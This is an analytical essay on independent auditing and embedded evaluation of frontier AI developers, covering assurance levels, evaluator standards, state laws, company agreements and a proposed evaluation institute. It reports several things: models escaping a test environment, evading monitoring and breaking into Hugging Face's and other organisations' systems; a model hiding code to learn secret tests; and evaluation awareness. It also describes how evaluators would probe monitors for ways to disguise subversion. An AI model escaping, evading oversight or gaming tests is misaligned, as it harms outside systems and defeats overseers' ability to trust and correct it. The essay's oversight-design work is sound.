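An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI and list, for each, what auditors would see and what they would have to believe without checking.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasible, as estimated in January |
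|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system for a few weeks, through an API, with some safeguards switched off and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| 2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices for months, with internal records and staff interviews | That the parts they sample are typical and nobody is deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
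| 3, high | Any system or decision for several years, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Everything, including the hardware, with several separate teams and surprise inspections | That the chips' supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound | Possibly late 2027 |

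Level one was the highest anyone had reached by January. Auditors at this level can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policies and its documents. They might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of work, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would know little about the company's other models, and their conclusion would soon be out of date.

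At level two, auditors repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. They also check that the model they examine is the one customers use, and compare the company's rules for releasing a model with records of what its staff did. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but determined fraud could go undetected.

If a developer secretly trained a second model, a level-one auditor would have no reason to look for it, and a level-two auditor might not sample the records that mention it. At level three, auditors would account for the company's computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days over 30 days. If the declared training runs took 2 million and customers' requests took 700,000, the auditors would ask what happened to the other 300,000. A company could defeat this check by falsifying its usage records, so at level four,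 auditors would also test the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who revealed unrecorded computing.

In January, Brundage and colleagues considered level three very difficult and level four infeasible. They gave dates for both on the assumption that large investments would start soon. They think level four may be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where auditors would have to assume that each side would cheat if it could. For now, they recommended level one for all frontier developers and level two for the most advanced.

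AVERI has since tried one of the techniques that level four would need. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google never saw. Both sides first approved the code that would run. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model then went into a sealed part of Google's computers, where the hardware could prove that it was running that code. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results. Google could not train Gemini to pass the test, and AVERI never held a copy of the model. But AVERI reported to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned something about the method and almost nothing about Gemini.

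Under the January proposal, an audit's conclusion would lapse when the conditions behind it changed, for instance when the developer updated the model. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. IQWiG similarly declared in 2009 that it could not assess reboxetine because Pfizer had withheld most of the evidence.

### The AEF-1 standard

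Evaluators and developers also need contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, had already written a standard for them, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment must not depend on what it finds. The evaluator has to check its staff's employment for conflicts of interest and disclose any ownership by the developer's competitors. The contract should also settle what the evaluator may do with its access. Without such terms, each evaluator has to negotiate alone with a much richer company that can choose another evaluator.

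Adoption of the standard is voluntary. METR, SecureBio (which studies biological risks) and Transluce (a nonprofit AI research lab) were among the first to use it, according to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of developers than AEF-1 can, but only of those that sign it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes a clause under which signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The clause's effect depends heavily on who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on that question.

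California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer can write both the assessment and the summary.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which AVERI had endorsed. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the precautions against them. Every year it must also "retain a third party" to audit its compliance with that part of the law.

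This is an audit in the strict sense, so an auditor could find that a developer met every requirement without judging whether its latest model was safe. The law's value will depend heavily on how demanding the framework has to be. New York City's hiring law shows the danger, because an employer can publish an audit with a terrible impact ratio and still comply.

In Illinois, the developer also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before Duflo's experiment. The state makes the audit compulsory, so a developer that dislikes one year's report cannot cancel the next year's audit, but it may still be able to look for a more lenient auditor.

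### The first embedded assessments

Outsiders could learn little from API tests about how developers used their own models. Companies increasingly use their most capable models, sometimes before release, to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. The safety of this work depends on what the models are allowed to do and whether anyone notices when they misbehave.

METR studied these risks from 16 February to 16 March in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said it noted every redaction that was important to its conclusions in the report.

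In March METR also carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, in which an outsider has access similar to an employee's. By METR's account, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR considered one of them very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a tester using an API would probably have missed it. Still, the assessment was a pilot and covered only part of the monitoring.

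The second embedded assessment followed an accident in July. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the models had behaved.

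The investigators from METR and Redwood could ask staff how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first had gaps. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists serious limits on their work. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than a few people could read in six days, so they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They had to work with what OpenAI agreed to show them, whereas the FDA inspector who found Upjohn's missing Panalba studies had a legal right to search the company's files.

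The incident revealed gaps in OpenAI's protections and monitoring, and the company said it had temporarily slowed model development at great cost. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. A Meta model reportedly did something similar. After these incidents, evaluators who could find such gaps early looked more useful to the companies themselves.

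Developers still had reasons to hesitate before admitting evaluators. An evaluator in the office may overhear trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. The evaluator's notes and reports may also end up in court, as happened when a federal judge made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that admits evaluators takes risks that its competitors can avoid by refusing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers supply the evaluators' computers, supervise their access and make them wait before joining a rival. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

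### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing the pace of AI development. He wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to much.

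On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on what would make evaluators inside AI companies credible. They wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and to speak to the company's board without going through managers. Companies could redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit. Each company would admit several organisations and let them say where they disagreed. The signatories also asked for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

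Another of their conditions was that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

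Accenture's evaluators would attack the newest models, test their alignment and check their safeguards. Anthropic would pay for this directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a common pool or a government, neither of which was available yet. A pool would resemble the fund that paid the pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment, but it would not remove the conflict of interest created by Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

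Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is broad enough that a company could claim to have kept it with a short test of one model, without offering the access that Amodei and Altman had promised.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because criminals or competitors might use some of it. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they could share. Anthropic wanted evaluators with expertise and no shares in the company they evaluate. It was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with other organisations,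 including Hugging Face.

The METR team has six members. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic gave the team equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

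This was a large change from Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's account of misalignment risk, when the company could have stopped publication altogether. The new access goes well beyond level one on AVERI's scale and comes closest to level two, which Brundage and colleagues had thought achievable by mid-2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

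METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden material was open to more than one interpretation. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found hard to interpret. When Cochrane's reviewers finally got Roche's reports on Tamiflu, other researchers could analyse the same trials and reach different conclusions, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with the evidence behind METR's assessment.

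METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set. METR based this view on a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data, so an outsider could hardly have made the same criticism.

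### OpenAI's dismissals and its November agreements

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The way Korbak communicated with METR was the problem, according to what Korbak reported being told, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

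In a letter, the three fired researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Even if OpenAI had a legitimate rule about confidential information, the way it enforced the rule may have frightened its staff. That would be a problem for embedded evaluators, who learn much of what they need from conversations with employees.

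On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what several of them will do. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

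Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The fourth assessor is Transluce.

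The assessors get model versions, source code and training data, and talk to staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo has published some of its terms, which let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can judge.

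Under a further condition, Apollo may publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The condition protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it might also keep an employee's warning private if the company will not confirm it and the documents do not show it.

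The table compares the terms.

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Redaction, delay and veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | None | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication |
| METR at Anthropic from October | Like an employee's | None | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto, and METR can disclose them |
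| Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR's | Anthropic pays | Accenture has fewer rights to publish than METR |
| Four assessors at OpenAI from November | Agreed separately for each assessment | None for METR | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI presented the agreements as keeping its promise under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and is glad that the company voluntarily let in credible assessors. But he points out that Altman promised employee-like access in September, which these agreements do not provide, and that some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. A pilot with limited access may be a sensible way to start, but OpenAI has given no public sign that it will lead to the access Altman promised.

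### Money, jobs and friendships

The more evidence stays secret, the more the public has to rely on the people who have seen it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these people are too close to the industry. He had earlier written that members of the AI Evaluator Forum were tied to AI companies through billionaires, the foundations they fund, and people who move between the two sides. People involved in the Forum replied by sending him AEF-1, which he searched for loopholes.

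Bak-Coleman found several gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses people who recently left a developer, used to consult for one or have a job offer from one. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Bak-Coleman also considers the rules on family, friends and colleagues too weak, and objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

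Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 would not stop the founder from taking part. The example is deliberately exaggerated, but each part could happen separately.

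His most difficult objection is that an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, so it has a reason to be gentle even if it is unpaid and owns no shares. Brundage and colleagues had made the same point in January, writing that separating payment from results was not enough. They proposed waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and standard terms that would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. The Forum's September letter went beyond AEF-1 in asking for protected funding. Neither proposal would require a developer to keep an evaluator it disliked.

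METR's closeness to Anthropic has attracted particular criticism. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that METR would have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if the same standards applied.

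These critics identify reasons why an evaluator might soften a report, but do not show that METR softened one. Its November review is some evidence that it did not, since METR publicly suggested that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. But the review does not settle whether METR was impartial, because METR also agreed with the company that the risk was low, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind its study of research at Anthropic.

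The White House has also had doubts about evaluators' ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Evaluators reply that very few people have the necessary skills. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise describes the number of qualified organisations as small. Most people who understand how frontier models are trained have worked at the companies that train them, or with people who now work there.

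The evaluators have a point, because excluding everyone with a friend at a developer might leave nobody competent. But conflicts of interest can still do harm when experts are scarce. Evaluators could disclose more, for instance about their donors' investments, and keep the people with the closest ties off a particular assessment.

### What the evaluators are supposed to check

Access is also of limited use if the company has made no clear claim to test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this problem soon after the September pledges. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could prove wrong. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell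 whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

Cotra is right that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests without knowing whether the tests were any good. Commenting on METR's new access, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stressed that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

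Some of the new work starts from definite claims. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to subvert them during internal use. Anthropic's August risk report also included a threshold that METR could dispute. These claims are specific enough for an evaluator to disagree with, but they are not standardised, so a reader cannot easily compare the two companies.

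### Who sets the terms

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that the evaluators lack. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic chose METR, agreed on what it could see and decides how long the arrangement lasts. Stanciuc pointed out that in September there were no common standards for what embedded evaluators could examine or had to report.

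Even sympathetic proposals leave developers a lot of control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists, as one option, a clause that would let a company withdraw before the findings were published. Its recommendations are stricter and include detailed public reports at least every three months, written reasons when a company refuses access, and a senior employee formally responsible for the response. The company would publish what it intended to do about each report, and the evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to its board.

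The Trump administration prefers to let the industry regulate itself, and the events of 2026 give that view some support. Anthropic admitted six evaluators and gave up its veto within about a month of Amodei's essay, though no law required it to do either, while Illinois will not require developers to have an audit until 2028. Companies can also revise contracts much faster than legislatures can revise laws, which is useful while nobody is sure what evaluators should look at.

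Self-policing works less well when a company changes its mind. If OpenAI never provides the access that Altman promised, METR can complain but cannot enforce the pledge. Companies that don't admit evaluators also avoid the legal and commercial risks that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted, so the least cautious developer may be the last to admit them.

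## Designing an AI evaluation institute from this record

A founder who wanted to check the claims of both developers and deployers would have to decide who appoints the evaluators, who pays them, what they can see, how they test a claim, who must respond to a finding, and what protects the institute from closure. The older evidence bodies offer guidance on all six decisions, but they mostly studied pills, lessons and cash payments, which, unlike AI systems, stay much the same during testing.

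### Who appoints the evaluators

A developer can choose its own evaluator, as the Illinois law allows, or a government or central body can choose for it. The best evidence on this choice comes from Gujarat, where false pollution readings fell sharply after factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors, who were assigned at random instead. Other changes came at the same time, so nobody knows whether random assignment would have been enough by itself.

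Assigning evaluators by lottery would work less well for AI. Gujarat had many audit firms, but if only five organisations could assess a frontier developer and two had conflicts of interest, the developer would soon know the other three well. Evaluations would also be harder to check. A second soot reading can expose a false one, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a model is misaligned.

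An institute could instead choose evaluators for their expertise and enforce the rules on conflicts of interest itself. At present, evaluators mostly enforce such rules themselves. Apollo Research, for example, keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation concerned. There is a strong case for not letting developers choose their evaluators, but much less evidence on how an institute should choose them.

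### What it would cost

Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days at the company, which works out to about $67,000 in credits per day. METR has estimated the cost of two months of work at over $10 million. Sixty days at the earlier rate would cost only $4 million, so METR's estimate must allow for more intensive work or other costs.

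The budget below is for an institute that covers five frontier developers and tests AI products in hospitals, schools and offices. I count the $10 million as spending on model use. I assumed the salaries, the number of investigations and the overheads. The cost of a trial is close to what EEF, the English schools charity, pays.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six at each developer, $400,000 each | $12 million |
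| Other staff | 40 people, $250,000 each | $10 million |
| Long investigations | One of two months at each developer, $10 million each | $50 million |
| Short investigations | Ten of six days at each developer, $400,000 each | $20 million |
| Trials of deployed tools | Ten, $700,000 each | $7 million |
| Security, lawyers and offices | | $8 million |
| Total | | $107 million |

Model use accounts for $70 million of this, or 65%. If the institute ran only two long investigations a year, the total would fall to $77 million, roughly the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The industry could afford either sum, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on their own arrangement.

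### Who pays

An evaluation institute can raise money most easily by charging the companies it evaluates. Apollo Research asks for payment at market rates that never depends on the outcome. This prevents a company from paying more for a favorable result, but Gujarat's auditors faced a subtler problem because factories could hire someone else next time. A fee is much safer if the company can't choose its evaluator.

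METR refuses fees, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. In the budget above, an institute that took no fees but relied on free tokens would get almost two-thirds of its resources from the developers it evaluated. A developer could punish it by giving it fewer tokens. This would be less of a threat if a law or contract fixed the number of tokens in advance.

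A levy would make every developer contribute to a common fund. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and paid for it with a compulsory charge on those companies and later on brokers. An AI levy could charge each developer the same amount or a share of its revenue. Suppose five developers together earn $100 billion a year from AI, divided as in the table.

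| Developer | AI revenue | Equal shares | Levy of 0.107% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $21.4 million | $53.5 million |
| B | $30 billion | $21.4 million | $32.1 million |
| C | $15 billion | $21.4 million | $16.1 million |
| D | $4.5 billion | $21.4 million | $4.8 million |
| E | $0.5 billion | $21.4 million | $0.5 million |

Equal shares would take more than 4% of E's revenue and about 0.04% of A's, so a levy on revenue looks fairer. A would then pay for most of the checks on E, which it may not mind if it fears a reckless competitor. But the institute would get half its money from A, whereas the PCAOB could draw on thousands of companies. The levy would have to be a legal debt so that A could not withhold payment after a bad report, and only a legislature can create such a debt.

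Government grants can pay for a large institute quickly, as they have in Britain. But ministers can also shrink it quickly, and in America the White House withheld money for education research that Congress had already approved. Philanthropists can act without a legislature, although the institute's budget is about six times what METR received in 2024 through the Audacious Project. Taking money from donors who already fear an AI catastrophe would also expose the institute to suspicion that it was looking for evidence of that danger.

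An endowment would protect the institute from a funder's anger, as EEF's has so far. The institute would need about $2.7 billion to spend $107 million a year indefinitely, if its investments earned 4% above inflation. It would need about $900 million to spend that much each year for ten years, at a return of 3%. EEF was much cheaper to endow because school trials don't require tens of millions of dollars of computing.

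Insurers have a different motive, since they lose money if they believe a false claim about safety. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers to carry explicit cover when they sell to the state. Insurers could reasonably pay for tests of ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. They are less suited to funding tests for catastrophes, because they have no history of claims to learn from and the damage could exceed what they could pay.

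A levy seems best for running costs, with an endowment to start the institute while legislators debate the levy. This is partly a guess, because none of the nine bodies whose survival I compared earlier relied on a levy.

### What the evaluators can see

The reboxetine and Tamiflu disputes show that an assessor should begin with a complete list of the evidence. For an AI developer, that list would cover its models, training runs, internal uses and safety tests. An AI institute could easily copy IQWiG's refusal to assess reboxetine without the evidence, since it needs no special power to publish that it could not reach a verdict. But a developer may not care about such a statement unless it could lose sales as a result, as Pfizer could.

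An AI evaluator has to look earlier in a product's life than a drug assessor usually does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also wants outsiders to assess training runs by examining intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and reward signals used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

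Evaluators could work under a contract that grants their requests for access by default. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists unannounced visits as an option, and notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Those inspectors have a legal right of entry, whereas a contract can provide similar access only as long as the developer is willing to keep the contract. A founder should therefore accept contracts at first and press for a law that gives evaluators the same right.

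Some secrecy will remain under any terms. Under its approach to transparency, published on 14 October 2026, METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions, but it noted that some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. An institute could let a second team see the same material and publish whether it agreed with the first. The public would still have to trust both teams, though each would have a reason to be careful.

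The evaluators' own computers are also a risk. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. An institute holding secrets from five developers would attract more capable attackers than these. Leaving the most sensitive material in each developer's building would be safer, even though evaluators would then depend on the developer's equipment.

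### How they test a claim

In the 1960s the National Academy of Sciences judged each drug claim by claim, because its label listed the conditions it was supposed to treat. AI models have no such label, which is partly why Cotra doubts there is much to verify yet. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

Apollo's answer is to agree on the claims first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods used to align and control it or its successors:

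- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning.

Cotra's objection applies most strongly to the second claim, since nobody knows how strong a test has to be. The fourth claim is about a safeguard and is easier to make precise. Suppose a developer says its monitoring would catch subversive reasoning by its AI agents. The institute and the developer would first agree on what "catch" means, for example that the monitor flags the reasoning within an hour and misses fewer than 1 case in 100. They would publish this definition, the method and the pass mark before testing.

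The evaluators would then write 1,000 records in which an agent plans to disable a safeguard or hide what it is doing, and mix them into the monitor's normal traffic over several weeks. The staff who review its alerts would not know which records were staged. If the true miss rate were 1%, the monitor would miss about ten, and the chance of 16 or more misses would be below 5%. Sixteen or more misses would count against the claim, four or fewer would support it, and five to 15 would leave it undecided.

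The evaluators would spend part of their time looking for a way to disguise subversion. Finding even one that worked reliably would also count against the claim, because a capable model might find it too. They would also compare the monitor's records with the company's computing bills, and finding agents that the monitor didn't cover would count against the claim as well.

Suppose the monitor missed only three staged cases (0.3%), but 8% of the agents' work was done on a research system that it never checked. If subversion were equally likely everywhere, the company would miss about 8.3% of it (8% plus 0.3% of the other 92%). The institute would report that the monitor worked well where the company used it, but that the claim was false for the company as a whole. It would also report which versions it had tested and the number of false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything is useless.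 It could not conclude that the model was safe, because nobody had tested whether the model would try to subvert anything.

The second example is a claim by a deployer, a hospital group, that an AI scribe saves each doctor 30 minutes a day. The institute would recruit 200 doctors and randomly choose 100 to get the scribe immediately and 100 to get it three months later. The main outcome would be the total time each doctor spent on records per working day, taken from the software's logs. This would include evening work and time spent correcting the scribe's drafts, because a doctor who writes less but edits more may save no time.

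Suppose the doctors with the scribe spend 12 minutes less per day on records, and individual doctors' times have a standard deviation of 25 minutes. The plausible range for the saving would then be about 5 to 19 minutes. The institute would publish that the scribe saved time but that the hospital's figure of 30 minutes was wrong, because it is well outside the range. If the range had run from −2 to 12 minutes, the trial would not have shown a saving.

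The institute would also ask reviewers to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the consultations. If the notes contained more invented or missing facts than a limit set in advance, that would count against the scribe, however much time it saved. The verdict would still not cover how doctors used the 12 minutes they saved.

Both reports would need a common format for readers to compare them with others. OpenAI says the most useful reports specify which claim the test was designed to check. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes disclosure principles for developers, governments and independent evaluators.

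### Who must respond

An institute can only publish its findings, or it can also require a public response or attach an automatic consequence to them. Publication alone has a poor record, both in American government after the Evidence Act and among the AI developers in the Belfer Center's study. Mexico's programme managers had to write improvement plans, and they made thousands of mostly modest changes. NICE had far more influence because its approval obliged the NHS to pay.

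The Mexican rule would transfer easily, since it only requires a named person at the developer to accept each finding, or explain why not, by a set date. Serious weaknesses would need a response within days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes eventually sending the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

Government purchasing rules could give the institute power closer to NICE's. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, especially for health and defence. If hospitals could buy only AI systems with a current verdict from the institute, developers would need it to evaluate their products. The rule might also tempt the institute to approve systems, since every delay would leave a hospital without software it wanted.

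It is unclear from this record whether an unfavorable evaluation should stop a developer from releasing a model. Since 1962, American law has kept new drugs off the market if they fail evaluation, but Congress had defined the necessary proof, and doctors agreed on what a controlled trial was. A regulator that blocked models based on today's alignment tests would sometimes block the wrong ones.

### What protects it from closure

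Legal duties, money that funders can't withdraw and a role in routine decisions all seem to have helped earlier bodies, though there are too few cases to tell which matters most. A founder could sensibly seek all three, starting with an endowment and adding a role in public purchasing later.

An AI institute could also stay open but become useless. EEF can always find another school, but an AI institute could not replace a frontier developer that withdrew access. If it had an endowment, it could then go on for years paying staff to test public models through an API. The institute therefore needs a right to see evidence as much as it needs funding.

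### Where the comparison with medicine is weakest

Streptomycin made in 1948 was much the same as streptomycin made a year later, but AI developers can change a model, its safeguards or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the vendor in the scribe trial replaced the model in the sixth week, the result would average the effects of two products.

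One advantage of software is that a hospital can easily switch it on or off for each doctor, so it could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version whenever the vendor made an update. America's welfare waivers similarly required states to leave some recipients under the old rules. The safeguard test is also easy to repeat once someone has built it, but a developer might gradually train its monitor on the staged cases, so evaluators would have to keep writing new ones.

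Evaluation awareness is a harder problem because the model being tested may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Patients may also behave differently because they are in a drug trial, but the drug itself can't. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness among the main limitations of tests on finished models.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no harmful behaviour, but in 960 of them the model's output mentions that it might be in a test. If every run were good evidence, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful behaviour was below 0.3%. If they trusted only the other 40 runs, they could rule out only rates above about 7%. Even that is optimistic, because those 40 runs may have been unusual, and signs of a test may affect a model's behaviour without being mentioned in its output. The 960 runs are still some evidence, since a model may behave normally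 even when its output mentions a test.

Models can also cheat on evaluations. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The measurement depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so quoting a single score would be misleading. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but the post was still open about the problem.

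Evaluators can rely less on staged tests by reading records of real internal use and checking what training rewarded. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to do both at OpenAI. In the safeguard example, evaluation awareness matters less because the staged cases test the monitor rather than the agent. But if the monitor is a language model, it might recognise the staged cases and check them more carefully than usual.

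### AI auditors with the same blind spots

People can't read millions of records, so evaluators increasingly use AI to do it. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI, they paid for their analysis with OpenAI credits, so they used the company's own models to investigate it. According to Perrigo, the researchers warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, explain why. An AI auditor from the same model family as the system it checks may share that system's training data, tools and safeguards, and so miss the same faults. If each misses a proportion *p* of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a proportion *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose each misses 20% of 1,000 faults.

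| Correlation between their misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 |
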